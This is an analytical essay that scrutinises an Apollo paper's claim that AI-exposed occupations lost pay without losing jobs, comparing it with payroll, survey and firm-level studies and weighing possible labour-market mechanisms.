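The 5.4% also differs from the 5.7% in the paper's table. It is probably the result for medium-sized occupations. One of the paper's charts gives numbers only for significant results, and these include a 5.4% loss with two asterisks. That loss cannot be for the second quartile, because the second quartile's result was not significant. The Next Web repeated the 5.4% as a result for the second quartile, also without saying that it was not significant.

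The losses shrink steadily as pay rises, but the differences between quartiles are uncertain. The lowest-paid quartile lost 7.9 points more than the highest-paid, with a standard error of about 4.2, which narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. A uniform loss of about 5% would fall within every quartile's 95% interval. The abstract's statement that the effect "is concentrated among the lowest earners" is therefore too strong. Low earners may well have lost more, but the estimates are also consistent with a similar loss among the highest earners.

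### Type of work and size of occupation

Of the three estimates by type of work, the one for sales and office jobs is the most informative, because this group contains four of the 11 high-exposure occupations, with about 70% of the workers in those 11, and many less exposed jobs to compare them with. The estimated loss of 7.3% is close to the headline figure, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 13%. Six more of the 11 are in management and professional work, where the estimated loss is about 4% and significant only at the 10% level.

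When occupations are divided into thirds by number of workers, the loss is 11.3% in the smallest third, apparently 5.4% in the middle third, and not significant in the largest. Edlich and Slok suggest that specialized roles are more exposed to AI and that a wider mix of tasks protects large occupations. They do not report standard errors for these estimates, so it is hard to judge whether the differences are real.

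If they are real, they are evidence against the $28 billion estimate of lost income, because three-quarters of the workers included in it are customer service representatives, wholesale sales representatives and market research analysts. All three occupations are almost certainly in the largest third.

### The 24.3% loss for service workers

Edlich and Slok advise caution about the service estimate because its sample is small, but they include it in the abstract without that warning. The Star quoted the abstract's full sentence without the warning, while The Next Web reported the warning. Converting the coefficient exactly gives a loss of 21.6%.

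The 239 observations come from about 23 occupations with service codes in the SOC, including police officers, hairdressers, restaurant cooks and childcare workers. (Table B1 lists all 321 occupations, not 307. The last 14, which include cooks and childcare workers, have scores of 0.02 or less.) Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes, are the only service occupation in the high-exposure group, with a score of 0.64. Concierges have the next-highest score, 0.19.

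Edlich and Slok seem to have used the exposure score rather than compared two groups. If so, the 24.3% is an extrapolation to a score of 1, far above that of any service job in the data, and the implied loss for medical transcriptionists relative to other service jobs would be about 13%. If they did compare two groups, the 24.3% is the difference between medical transcriptionists and other service workers.

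Transcriptionists would dominate the result even then, because they account for about 86% of the variation in scores among the 23 occupations. Because only one occupation is exposed, the small standard error doesn't show that the result is reliable. Transcriptionists held only 41,550 jobs in May 2025, according to WageDex's *Medical Transcriptionist Salary*, which compiles BLS figures.

Transcriptionists' real pay fell before ChatGPT's release and rose afterward. According to WageDex, their median pay in May 2025 dollars was $47,164 in 2015, $35,945 in 2021, $38,196 in 2022 and $40,410 in 2025. Despite the recent rise, real pay was about 9% lower on average in 2023–2025 than in 2015–2022, so a before-and-after comparison shows a loss.

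Part of the low point in 2021 may be an artifact of a new estimation method that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced that year. BLS reported average pay, before adjusting for inflation, of $37,310 in May 2020 and $34,220 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021*. A year later, average pay was back up to $37,090. But real pay had already fallen by 11% between 2015 and 2019, so the new method cannot explain the whole decline.

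Job numbers are better evidence that AI has affected this occupation. Employers reported 52,420 transcriptionists in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and about a fifth of those jobs were gone by May 2025. Real median pay rose by 3% over the same two years. If AI caused the change, it cut jobs without lowering pay, which is the opposite of what the paper reports for exposed occupations as a whole.

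### Employment losses in two groups

Edlich and Slok report no detectable effect on employment, but two employment estimates in their subgroup tables are significant at the 5% level. The coefficient for the second pay quartile corresponds to a 41% fall in employment and the one for service work to a 27% fall, but they mention neither in the text.

The 41% fall is hard to believe as an effect on the 11 high-exposure occupations, because none of them lost more than 17.2% of its jobs between 2022 and 2024. If the regression used the exposure score, an occupation scoring 0.6 would have lost about 27% relative to one scoring 0, which is still large. The 95% interval is also very wide, from a fall of 3% to a fall of 64%. The result could be due to chance, because the two subgroup tables contain eight employment estimates. Even if AI had no effect, at least one of eight independent tests would be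 significant about a third of the time.

The estimated job loss in service occupations has the same weakness as the 24.3% pay loss, since both depend heavily on medical transcriptionists. Both estimates come from the same 23 occupations, so it would be inconsistent to put the pay loss in the abstract and ignore the job loss. Together, they would mean that service workers lost both pay and jobs, which again suggests weaker demand.

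### The post-pandemic rise in low-wage pay

The 10.7% loss in the lowest-paid quartile is based on more occupations than the figure for service work, but it might have little to do with AI. Low-paid workers whose jobs involve little AI tend to work in person, in restaurants, shops and care. Pay for low-paid workers grew unusually fast after the pandemic, and if in-person jobs gained most, low-paid office jobs would have fallen behind even without AI.

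Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, attribute part of this growth to stronger competition for workers. Young people without college degrees became more likely to leave for better-paid jobs, and those who changed employers made most of the gains. By the paper's measure, fast pay growth at the bottom offset about a third of the rise in wage inequality over the previous four decades. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, points to soaring demand for front-line, in-person service workers.

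The faster wage growth among low-paid workers was large enough to matter for Apollo's result. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* gives yearly figures for the 10th-percentile wage, which 90% of workers exceed. After inflation, this wage averaged about 14% more in 2023–2025 than in 2015–2022, while the median and 90th-percentile wages were each about 6% higher. This difference of 7 or 8 points is about as large as the difference between Apollo's estimates for the lowest- and highest-paid quartiles.

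This would explain the whole difference only if low-paid jobs with high AI exposure had none of the extra growth. These jobs probably had some, because call centers and restaurants can compete for the same workers.

Customer service representatives are the largest low-paid occupation in the high-exposure group. Adjusted for inflation, the yearly figures in WageDex's *Customer Service Representatives Salary* show that their median pay fell by 4.6% between May 2019 and May 2022, while the 10th-percentile wage rose by about 8%. Over the next three years, their real pay rose by 7.7%, compared with about 6% at the 10th percentile. These workers fell behind before ChatGPT and have kept up since, the reverse of the pattern expected if AI had held down their pay. The earlier relative decline could still appear as a loss in Apollo's before-and-after comparison.

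Employers may also have given white-collar workers flexible hours and more work from home instead of the higher wages that blue-collar workers received, according to Markus' Academy's introduction to a talk by Autor, *Unexpected Compression*.

Table B1 gives this explanation less support. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose by an average of 2.2% in the 22 service occupations other than medical transcription, and by 2.7% in the 40 office and administrative occupations. If pay for in-person jobs grew faster, it must have done so mostly before 2022. The table also gives little support to the idea that AI held down office pay. Real pay rose by an average of 2.6% in office occupations with exposure scores of 0.3 or more, and by 2.8% in the others.

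In November 2025, Slok wrote that low-income households had seen faster wage growth than others before and during the pandemic but had since fallen behind, according to Fortune (2025). He cited Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta figures showing that annual pay growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers had slowed from 7.5% in 2022 to about 3.5%, before adjusting for inflation. The July paper mentions neither the earlier faster growth nor the slowdown.

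Wage growth for the same workers has stayed low in 2026. The Atlanta Fed put it at 3.6% in April, according to American Default's *Labor Market*. The Economic Policy Institute found that the 10th-percentile wage, adjusted for inflation, grew by 2.4% a year from 2019 to 2024, then fell by 0.3% in 2025. The institute attributes the fall to a labor market weakened by tariffs, deportations and federal layoffs. However, Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* shows, with data through November 2025, that low-wage workers have mostly kept their earlier gains relative to other workers.

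Researchers disagree about when the boom ended. O'Trakoun finds that weekly earnings in the bottom tenth have grown more slowly than the median since 2023. In the Economic Policy Institute's hourly data, pay at the 10th percentile was still growing faster than the median in 2024. Changes in working hours may explain some of the disagreement, because they affect weekly earnings but not hourly pay.

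AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown, because pay growth has also been weak in work with little exposure to AI. Restaurant cooks have an exposure score of 0.01, yet their median pay rose by only 1.5% in the year to May 2025, according to WageDex's *Cooks, Restaurant Salary*. Prices rose by about 2.4% over the same period, and customer service representatives' pay rose by 4.5%. In 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that advertised pay in accommodation and food services was growing by 2.6% a year, the slowest rate of any industry it tracked.

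Researchers can test the two explanations with wage data from after the boom. If fast growth in in-person pay created the gap in the lowest-paid quartile, the gap should narrow as newer data replace the boom years, whereas it should widen as more firms adopt AI if AI created it. Edlich and Slok could begin by publishing yearly estimates for that quartile.

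## What payroll records, government records and surveys show

Average pay in an occupation can change because employers change what they pay or because different people do the work. Edlich and Slok cannot separate the two, because they have one average per occupation and no information about individuals. Other researchers have followed individual workers, and a few also know which workers or firms use AI. Their findings on employment are mostly compatible with Apollo's, but their estimates for pay range from a clear loss for exposed workers to a small gain.

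### Payroll records

ADP handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by Eloundou's theoretical exposure and divides them into fifths.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers is mainly due to a drop in hiring, since those in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave.

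A study of whole occupations could easily miss this. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so losing a fifth of them would cut an occupation's total employment by about 2%, far less than the 16% fall that Apollo's comparison could have detected. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the sample as a whole.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues come close to contradicting Apollo on pay. They find little difference in pay trends by age or exposure, and conclude that firms are adjusting "through employment rather than base compensation." But their averages, like Apollo's, rise when firms hire fewer junior workers, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose young workers are a tenth of an occupation and earn 30% less than their colleagues. Losing a fifth of them would raise average pay by about 0.6%.

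To get around this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer. Real base pay for these workers grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. Edlich and Slok report an effect in the same direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the difference small compared with the 20-point divergence in young workers' employment, but they give no figure for it in their main text. Apollo's result probably amounts to a pay gap of 3%, which would also look small compared with 20 points.

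Their results for new hires are harder to reconcile with Apollo's. Starting pay for young workers has no obvious relationship with exposure, and for older hires it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. However, ADP's base pay figures exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed occupations. The government survey Apollo used counts commissions, so a cut in sales representatives' commissions could show up there but not in the payroll data.

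Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, and the size of the effect depends on what they control for. Employment of young workers fell 18 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. When they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap is 9 points and only marginally significant. It isn't clear which figure is better. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI may also be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

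The pandemic also makes the data harder to interpret. Young employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 are harder to explain as an after-effect of the pandemic, because relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years.

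The size of the decline may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points, and not statistically significant, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and differ most in education, health and public administration. Young people in office industries seem to be losing ground in exposed jobs, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

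Two further results make AI a more likely cause. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared automated and augmentative use of Claude, and found that only automated use predicted lower employment among young workers, by about 10 points for each standard deviation. For workers over 40, augmentative use was associated with slightly faster job growth. This difference gives some support to Anthropic's decision to count automated use more heavily, at least for a study of jobs.

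Pay follows the same pattern. Equitable Growth estimates that a 1% increase in exposure to automated use is associated with 2.3% lower hourly wages, and the same increase in exposure to augmentative use with 2.5% higher wages. For exposure to both kinds together, the figure is only 0.5%.

### Other comparisons of occupations

Azar and colleagues come closest to testing Apollo's design. In the government wage survey, they found that exposed occupations lost pay with no significant change in employment. They then used data from Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés and job postings, to see which workers lost pay and whether they changed jobs. The data let them compare more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and year.

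After ChatGPT's release, starting pay for new positions at the 90th percentile of exposure fell by an average of 5.8% relative to those at the 10th percentile. In the first half of 2026, the gap was 10.8%. Changes in new workers' gender, race, education and experience explain very little of this. Revelio estimates most starting pay from the firm, job title, location and other details, rather than observing it directly. The 8.7% decline in advertised wages is therefore an important check, because those wages don't have to be estimated.

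By 2026, starting pay had fallen behind by about 7.5% for junior positions, 3.2% for mid-level positions and a statistically insignificant 1.8% for senior ones. The pay losses were more than twice as large at firms with over 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50. Azar and colleagues separated rank from age and found pay losses among junior workers of every age group, including those over 40. The job losses in the ADP data are confined to young workers, so the pay losses and job losses may be affecting different people.

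Exposed workers also became less likely to change employers. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, the share moving to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level. The share leaving for a long spell without work did not change significantly. Azar and colleagues also estimated that workers' decisions to leave depended less on the wages their firm offered after ChatGPT's release, with the largest drop in highly exposed occupations.

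As a check, Azar and colleagues replaced the theoretical exposure score with one based on Claude usage. This is the closest to a rerun of Apollo's comparison with better controls, although it uses an earlier release of Anthropic's data. The coefficient on starting pay was still negative and significant, but it shrank from −0.140 to −0.041. The two scores may have different spreads, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable. They treat the usage-based coefficient as descriptive, because pay may affect how much people use AI.

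Economists at two Federal Reserve banks made simpler comparisons, with mixed results. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis of the Dallas Fed plotted wage growth since fall 2022 against AI exposure for 205 occupations and found no relationship. He then allowed the relationship to vary with each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The table gives the change in yearly wage growth associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

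| Experience premium | Change in yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points, not significant |
| High (90th percentile) | +0.2 points |

Even the largest of these losses would total less than 1% over three years. They are still relevant to Apollo's finding that low earners lost most, because many jobs with a small experience premium pay badly. Davis's examples include fast-food cooks, ticket agents and dry cleaners. He suggests that AI can replace both beginners and veterans in jobs where experience matters little. But Davis measures wage growth against its pre-pandemic trend, so the post-pandemic rise in pay for low-wage, in-person work could also explain his result, as it could Apollo's.

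Davis also found that average weekly pay in computer systems design rose 16.7% after fall 2022, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 7.5% nationally. Employment in that industry fell 5% over the same period, so having fewer beginners may explain part of the rise.

*Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), used the same government survey as Apollo but exposure scores based on Microsoft Copilot. It compared 38 of the highest-scoring occupations with 35 of the lowest-scoring from 2019 to 2024. The pay changes below combine the paper's yearly figures, which don't appear to be adjusted for inflation.

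| | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 2019–2024 | +4.1% | −1.3% |
| Average pay, 2019–2022 | +13.3% | +3.6% |
| Average pay, 2022–2024 | +7.4% | +20.8% |

Measured from 2022, pay in the high-scoring occupations fell about 11% behind pay in the low-scoring group. Measured from 2019, the gap is less than 3%, because the high-scoring occupations had pulled ahead before ChatGPT's release. Much of the later reversal came in 2023, when average pay in the low-scoring group rose by 13.4%. A jump that large is suspicious in a survey that pools three years of answers. It may have come from a few small occupations, or from a change in how BLS used reported wages, which BLS completed that year. Broady and colleagues do not adjust for any other differences between the groups, so their figures provide little evidence about AI's effect. But the figures show how much the choice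 of baseline year can affect results from the data that Apollo used.

### Workers and firms that adopted AI

An exposure score does not measure whether a particular worker or firm uses AI. Two groups of economists have linked records of AI use to pay records, and neither found a general fall in pay.

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026), presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in July, uses W-2 forms, on which US employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax authorities. It links the forms to a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI and when they adopted it. A second Census survey provides occupations for about 16% of the workers, or 500,000 observations.

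The researchers studied firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, comparing workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations with their colleagues at the same firm. An occupation's exposure score depends on how closely its tasks resemble the AI work that people describe in résumés. Health records specialists, economists and management analysts rank near the top. After adoption, exposed workers' pay grew 2% to 3% more than their colleagues'. The gains were larger in occupations where firms tend to do their own AI research. Exposed workers were no more likely than their colleagues to have the very low earnings that suggest a layoff.

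Despite this average gain, exposed workers at firms that reduced their workforce had lost roughly 6% to 7% in pay two years after adoption. Pay and employment fell together at these firms, as one would expect if demand for the work had weakened. Edlich and Slok instead describe pay falling while employment holds steady.

However, Chequer and colleagues mostly measured the effects of an earlier kind of AI. Their pay records end in 2023, so they include only one full year after ChatGPT's release, and the survey's definition of AI covers any machine that can perceive, analyze and respond to its environment. Fewer than 5% of firms used AI in production at the time, and these early adopters may have been unusually successful or well run. Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not capture the effects of modern chatbots, and have prepared a version with 2024 records that awaits Census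 approval.

Danish researchers have better data on chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, software development, accounting and teaching. Their latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings and hours through December 2024.

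Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after the technology arrived. They found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users, for people who said chatbots made them much more productive, and in each of the 11 occupations. Most of these Danish workers negotiate pay with their employer every year, so their wages could have responded.

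Chatbots were still changing how people worked. In workplaces that encouraged their use and provided tools and training, 93% of workers had used them on the job, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Adopters were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average. Occupational averages like Apollo's would miss this gain because these workers' new pay counts toward a different occupation.

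Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for the United States, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Either something other than AI is responsible, or AI affects hiring even at firms that have not adopted it, perhaps because employers expect to need fewer people later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that comparisons between firms can mislead because adoption is hard to measure and firms that adopt AI differ from the rest.

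### Household and employer surveys

Household surveys include people without jobs, who are missing from payroll records. In the Anthropic study that introduced the exposure score Apollo uses, Massenkoff and McCrory applied the score to the Current Population Survey. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen very slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is not statistically significant. They estimate they could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point.

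They did find that fewer young people are being hired into the most exposed occupations. Each month, about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate has held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it is 14% below its 2022 level, a drop that is barely statistically significant and does not appear among workers over 25. This fits the ADP evidence, but young people who were not hired into exposed jobs may have taken other jobs, stayed in their current ones or returned to school. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations has not risen.

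*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects on job postings and layoffs across all ages. Postings were slightly lower in more exposed occupations and moves out of work slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Workers are much more pessimistic than these results justify. In a March 2026 survey, American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. The average was 25% among those who use AI at work and 18% among those who don't.

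Far fewer people say they have already lost a job to AI. Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, asked 1,250 employed Americans in July and August how AI had affected their careers since 2023. About 3% said they had lost a job because of it, 6% said they had gotten a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they believed was related to AI.

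The 3% could be too low, because Dixon surveyed only people with jobs and so missed anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another. It could also be too high, because it represents fewer than 40 respondents and workers often can't know why an employer let them go. The figure for promotions is relevant to the debate about pay because a programmer who becomes a manager thanks to her AI skills earns more but no longer counts in the programmers' average, which may then fall.

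AI can also reduce demand for workers without anyone losing a job. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. A contractor who gets fewer assignments still counts as employed, and the lost work would not appear in the government wage survey either, because it excludes the self-employed.

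Employers report replacing few workers with AI so far. In an August survey of businesses in its region, the New York Fed (2026) found that firms using AI were much more likely to retrain workers than to replace them. Just over a third of the service firms that use AI had retrained staff because of it, and about 13% had hired more people.

### Where the disagreements come from

The table sets out how each study of pay measured exposure and whom it compared.

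| Study | Groups compared | Measure of AI exposure or use | Relative pay of the exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edlich and Slok | Occupations | Claude usage and theory | Lower |
| Azar and colleagues | Occupations in the same industry or firm | Theory | Lower |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupations in ADP's records | Theory | Little different |
| Davis | Occupations | Theory | No different on average |
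| Broady and colleagues | Occupations | Copilot usage | Higher growth to 2022, lower after |
| Chequer and colleagues | Colleagues at firms that adopted AI | AI work described in résumés | Higher |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users and non-users | Workers' own reports | No different |

The most serious conflict is over starting pay. Azar and colleagues find that it has fallen well behind in exposed occupations, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no such pattern. Both use Eloundou's exposure score and data to June 2026, so neither the score nor the period can explain the conflict. The payroll figures record what employers actually paid, but Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm, which matters if exposed workers are concentrated in firms that have raised everyone's pay. The increases in computer systems design suggest that this may be happening. Comparing starting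 pay within ADP's firms, limited to office-based industries, would show whether the difference in method explains the conflict.

The study that best supports Apollo's conclusion does not confirm Apollo's estimate, because it compares workers within firms or industries and Edlich and Slok do not. In that respect their method is closer to those of Davis and of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who find little or no difference in pay.

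The Danish result is easier to reconcile with a loss of pay in exposed occupations. If AI makes customer support cheaper to provide and employers respond by holding down pay for all support staff, chatbot users and non-users would lose equally, and comparing them would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's findings are still evidence against individual workers gaining or losing pay by using chatbots themselves, at least through 2024.

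Chequer and colleagues and Azar and colleagues both compare workers within firms but find effects in opposite directions. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Chequer and colleagues' pay records stop in 2023, and the loss that Azar and colleagues report did not become significant in the government wage data until 2024. The two groups also measure different kinds of pay. W-2 forms mostly cover people who already have jobs, whose wages employers rarely cut outright, whereas a firm can offer less for a new position as soon as demand weakens.

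The choice of exposure score seems to matter more for pay than for young workers' jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, including the one based on Copilot, and each time employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 10% to 13%. When Azar and colleagues switched to Claude usage, their estimated coefficient for pay shrank by about 70%, though part of the drop may come from the difference in scale.

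The studies of employment measure different things, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment rate excludes young people who have stopped looking for work or gone back to school, and Hartley and colleagues' layoff data don't include jobs that firms never filled. Entry-level hiring can therefore slow while unemployment stays stable, layoffs remain few and, in Apollo's data, an occupation's total employment shows no detectable change.

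## Why pay might fall while employment holds

Edlich and Slok's explanation is that firms keep the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. They have no data on productivity or profits, so this is an interpretation of a negative coefficient for pay and an insignificant one for employment. Several other mechanisms could produce the same results, and each has different implications for who loses and what happens next.

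### Wage savings and flat profit margins

Slok's notes on profits give some reason to doubt this explanation. Ten days after the paper came out, Slok (2026) wrote in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that the AI boom was raising margins at companies that sell AI but not at those that buy it. Margins in health care had halved since 2015, and those in consumer staples had stayed near 6%. According to figures he gave Fortune (2026) in July, margins at the seven technology giants rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while those in the rest of the S&P 500 stayed around 10%.

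Slok made a stronger claim on October 24, when the summary of Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* put the financial payoff from AI for the rest of corporate America at "zero." Colliander (2026), a Swedish news report on the note in *Toppekonomen*, adds that Slok saw no effect on productivity either.

Taken literally, the two claims conflict, because a firm that pays less for the same work makes more profit unless the money goes somewhere else. But the profit gains could be real and still too small to see. If firms with combined sales of $10 trillion and a 10% profit margin received the whole $28 billion that Edlich and Slok estimate workers have lost, their margin would rise to just under 10.3%.

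Productivity gains would be almost as hard to see. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews field experiments in which AI raised productivity by 15% to 30%. A gain of that size among the 3.7% of workers in high-exposure occupations would raise average output per worker by only about 0.6% to 1.1%.

The savings may also have gone to AI companies. Slok says the 493 companies outside the technology giants are spending heavily on AI. But he argues in Apollo Academy's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve* that competition between model builders is driving prices toward zero, which should leave more of the gains with buyers. In August, Fortune (2026) put the operating margin of companies that make models and applications at −59%, so their customers are paying well below cost.

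The savings may instead have gone to the firms' own customers. If competition forces a firm to cut its prices as its costs fall, output per worker can rise while revenue per worker and margins stay flat. This would fit Slok's figures for margins and revenue per employee, but not his finding of no effect on productivity.

The two claims are easiest to reconcile if "zero" means "too small to show in totals for 493 companies." In that case, the totals can't support his explanation of the wage gap either.

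### Weaker demand for the work

AI can reduce demand for workers in an occupation even as it makes them more productive. Suppose each support agent can handle 25% more calls, but customers make only 10% more. At the current wage, employers would need 12% fewer agents (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88).

Whether this reduces pay or jobs depends on how readily people leave the occupation when its pay falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage change in the number of people willing to do a job when its pay changes by 1%. The elasticity of labor demand is the percentage by which employers increase the number of workers they want when pay falls by 1%. For small changes:

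change in pay = −(fall in demand) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

change in employment = supply elasticity × change in pay

The table applies these formulas to the 12% fall in demand, with a demand elasticity of 1.

| Elasticity of labor supply | Change in pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody leaves) | −12% | 0% |
| 0.2 | −10% | −2% |
| 1 | −6% | −6% |
| 3 | −3% | −9% |

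When pay in an occupation falls, employment holds only if hardly anyone leaves. That is plausible for a year or two, especially among people whose skills are worth little in other occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that moving between jobs is slow and costly, although most economic models only compare the labor market before and after a change.

In the second formula, the supply elasticity equals the change in employment divided by the change in pay. Apollo's coefficients are −0.0639 for employment and −0.0667 for pay, which gives an elasticity of 0.96. If weaker demand were the only cause, the paper's best estimates would mean that pay and jobs had fallen about equally. The employment estimate is so imprecise that the data are also compatible with any elasticity from 0 to about 3.5. The elasticity is the same whether the regression used the exposure score or compared two groups,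 because that choice would rescale both coefficients equally.

If demand is the cause, the losses should shift from pay to jobs as workers retrain and students choose other careers. Some historical evidence supports this. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, studied 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. Occupations that lost tasks lost employment relative to others, but their pay did not fall.

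Apollo's estimated pay losses are largest in the lowest-paid occupations, which weaker demand does not easily explain. Low-paid jobs usually require less training, so a data entry keyer can probably move to other office work more easily than a database architect can leave computing. Weaker demand should therefore cause larger job losses and smaller pay losses in low-paid occupations than in high-paid ones, unless AI reduced demand for low-paid work much more. Apollo's employment estimate for the lowest-paid quartile is too imprecise to test this.

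### Losing the expert part of a job

AI can also change who is able to do a job. Autor and Thompson begin with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

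The explanation assumes that people who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who qualifies for the occupation.

For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over tracking stock and calculating prices, which had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking. More people could do the job, so employment grew and pay fell.

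Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations. This did not open the occupation to more people, because applicants still had to be able to do the hard tasks. Clerks spent more of their day on work that few other people could do, so each clerk produced more of it and earned more. Fewer people were qualified for the changed job, and employment fell.

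The same task can be expert work in one occupation and a chore in another. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of proofreading, which is skilled work for an editorial assistant but not for a professor. An exposure score that counts proofreading equally in both jobs can't predict which way pay will move.

Autor and Thompson measured expertise by looking for uncommon, specialized words in task descriptions. An occupation's pay rose by 18% when the expertise it required rose by one standard deviation, and fell by a similar proportion when the requirement fell.

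Losing expert tasks should lower an occupation's pay and raise its employment. Employment could stay flat if AI also reduces demand for the occupation's workers. Suppose the elasticities of labor supply and demand are both 1, demand falls by 6%, and the number of people able and willing to do the job at the current wage rises by 6%. Pay then falls by 6% and employment does not change, because both changes lower pay but have opposite effects on employment. This seems to be the most natural way to get Apollo's result in a competitive labor market, though it would be a coincidence if the two effects on employment canceled exactly.

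Autor and Thompson's argument could also explain larger pay losses among low earners. They write that simple calculations and routine information processing were often the most expert tasks in basic clerical jobs, while the same tasks were supporting work in professional jobs. If AI takes over routine paperwork, record keepers should lose pay and professionals should gain. Apollo's estimated losses do shrink as pay rises, but they don't turn into gains for the highest earners.

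Evidence from the AI era is mixed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries. In jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks, pay rose slightly in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, as the theory predicts.

An appendix to the Apollo paper cites evidence from PwC that only partly fits the theory. As the theory predicts, pay has grown faster in "professionalized" roles, where AI complements expertise, than in "democratized" roles, where it lowers the skill threshold. But jobs also grew twice as fast in the professionalized roles, where the theory predicts slower growth. Autor and Thompson similarly expect AI to lower the pay of junior software engineers and perhaps bring more people into the field, but payroll records show fewer young workers in exposed jobs.

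Customer service representatives, who make up almost half of Apollo's high-exposure workers, had fewer jobs and higher real pay in 2024 than in 2022. The much smaller group of data entry keyers did too. Both occupations look more like accounting clerks than inventory clerks, perhaps because AI took over the simple inquiries and entries and left the difficult ones to people.

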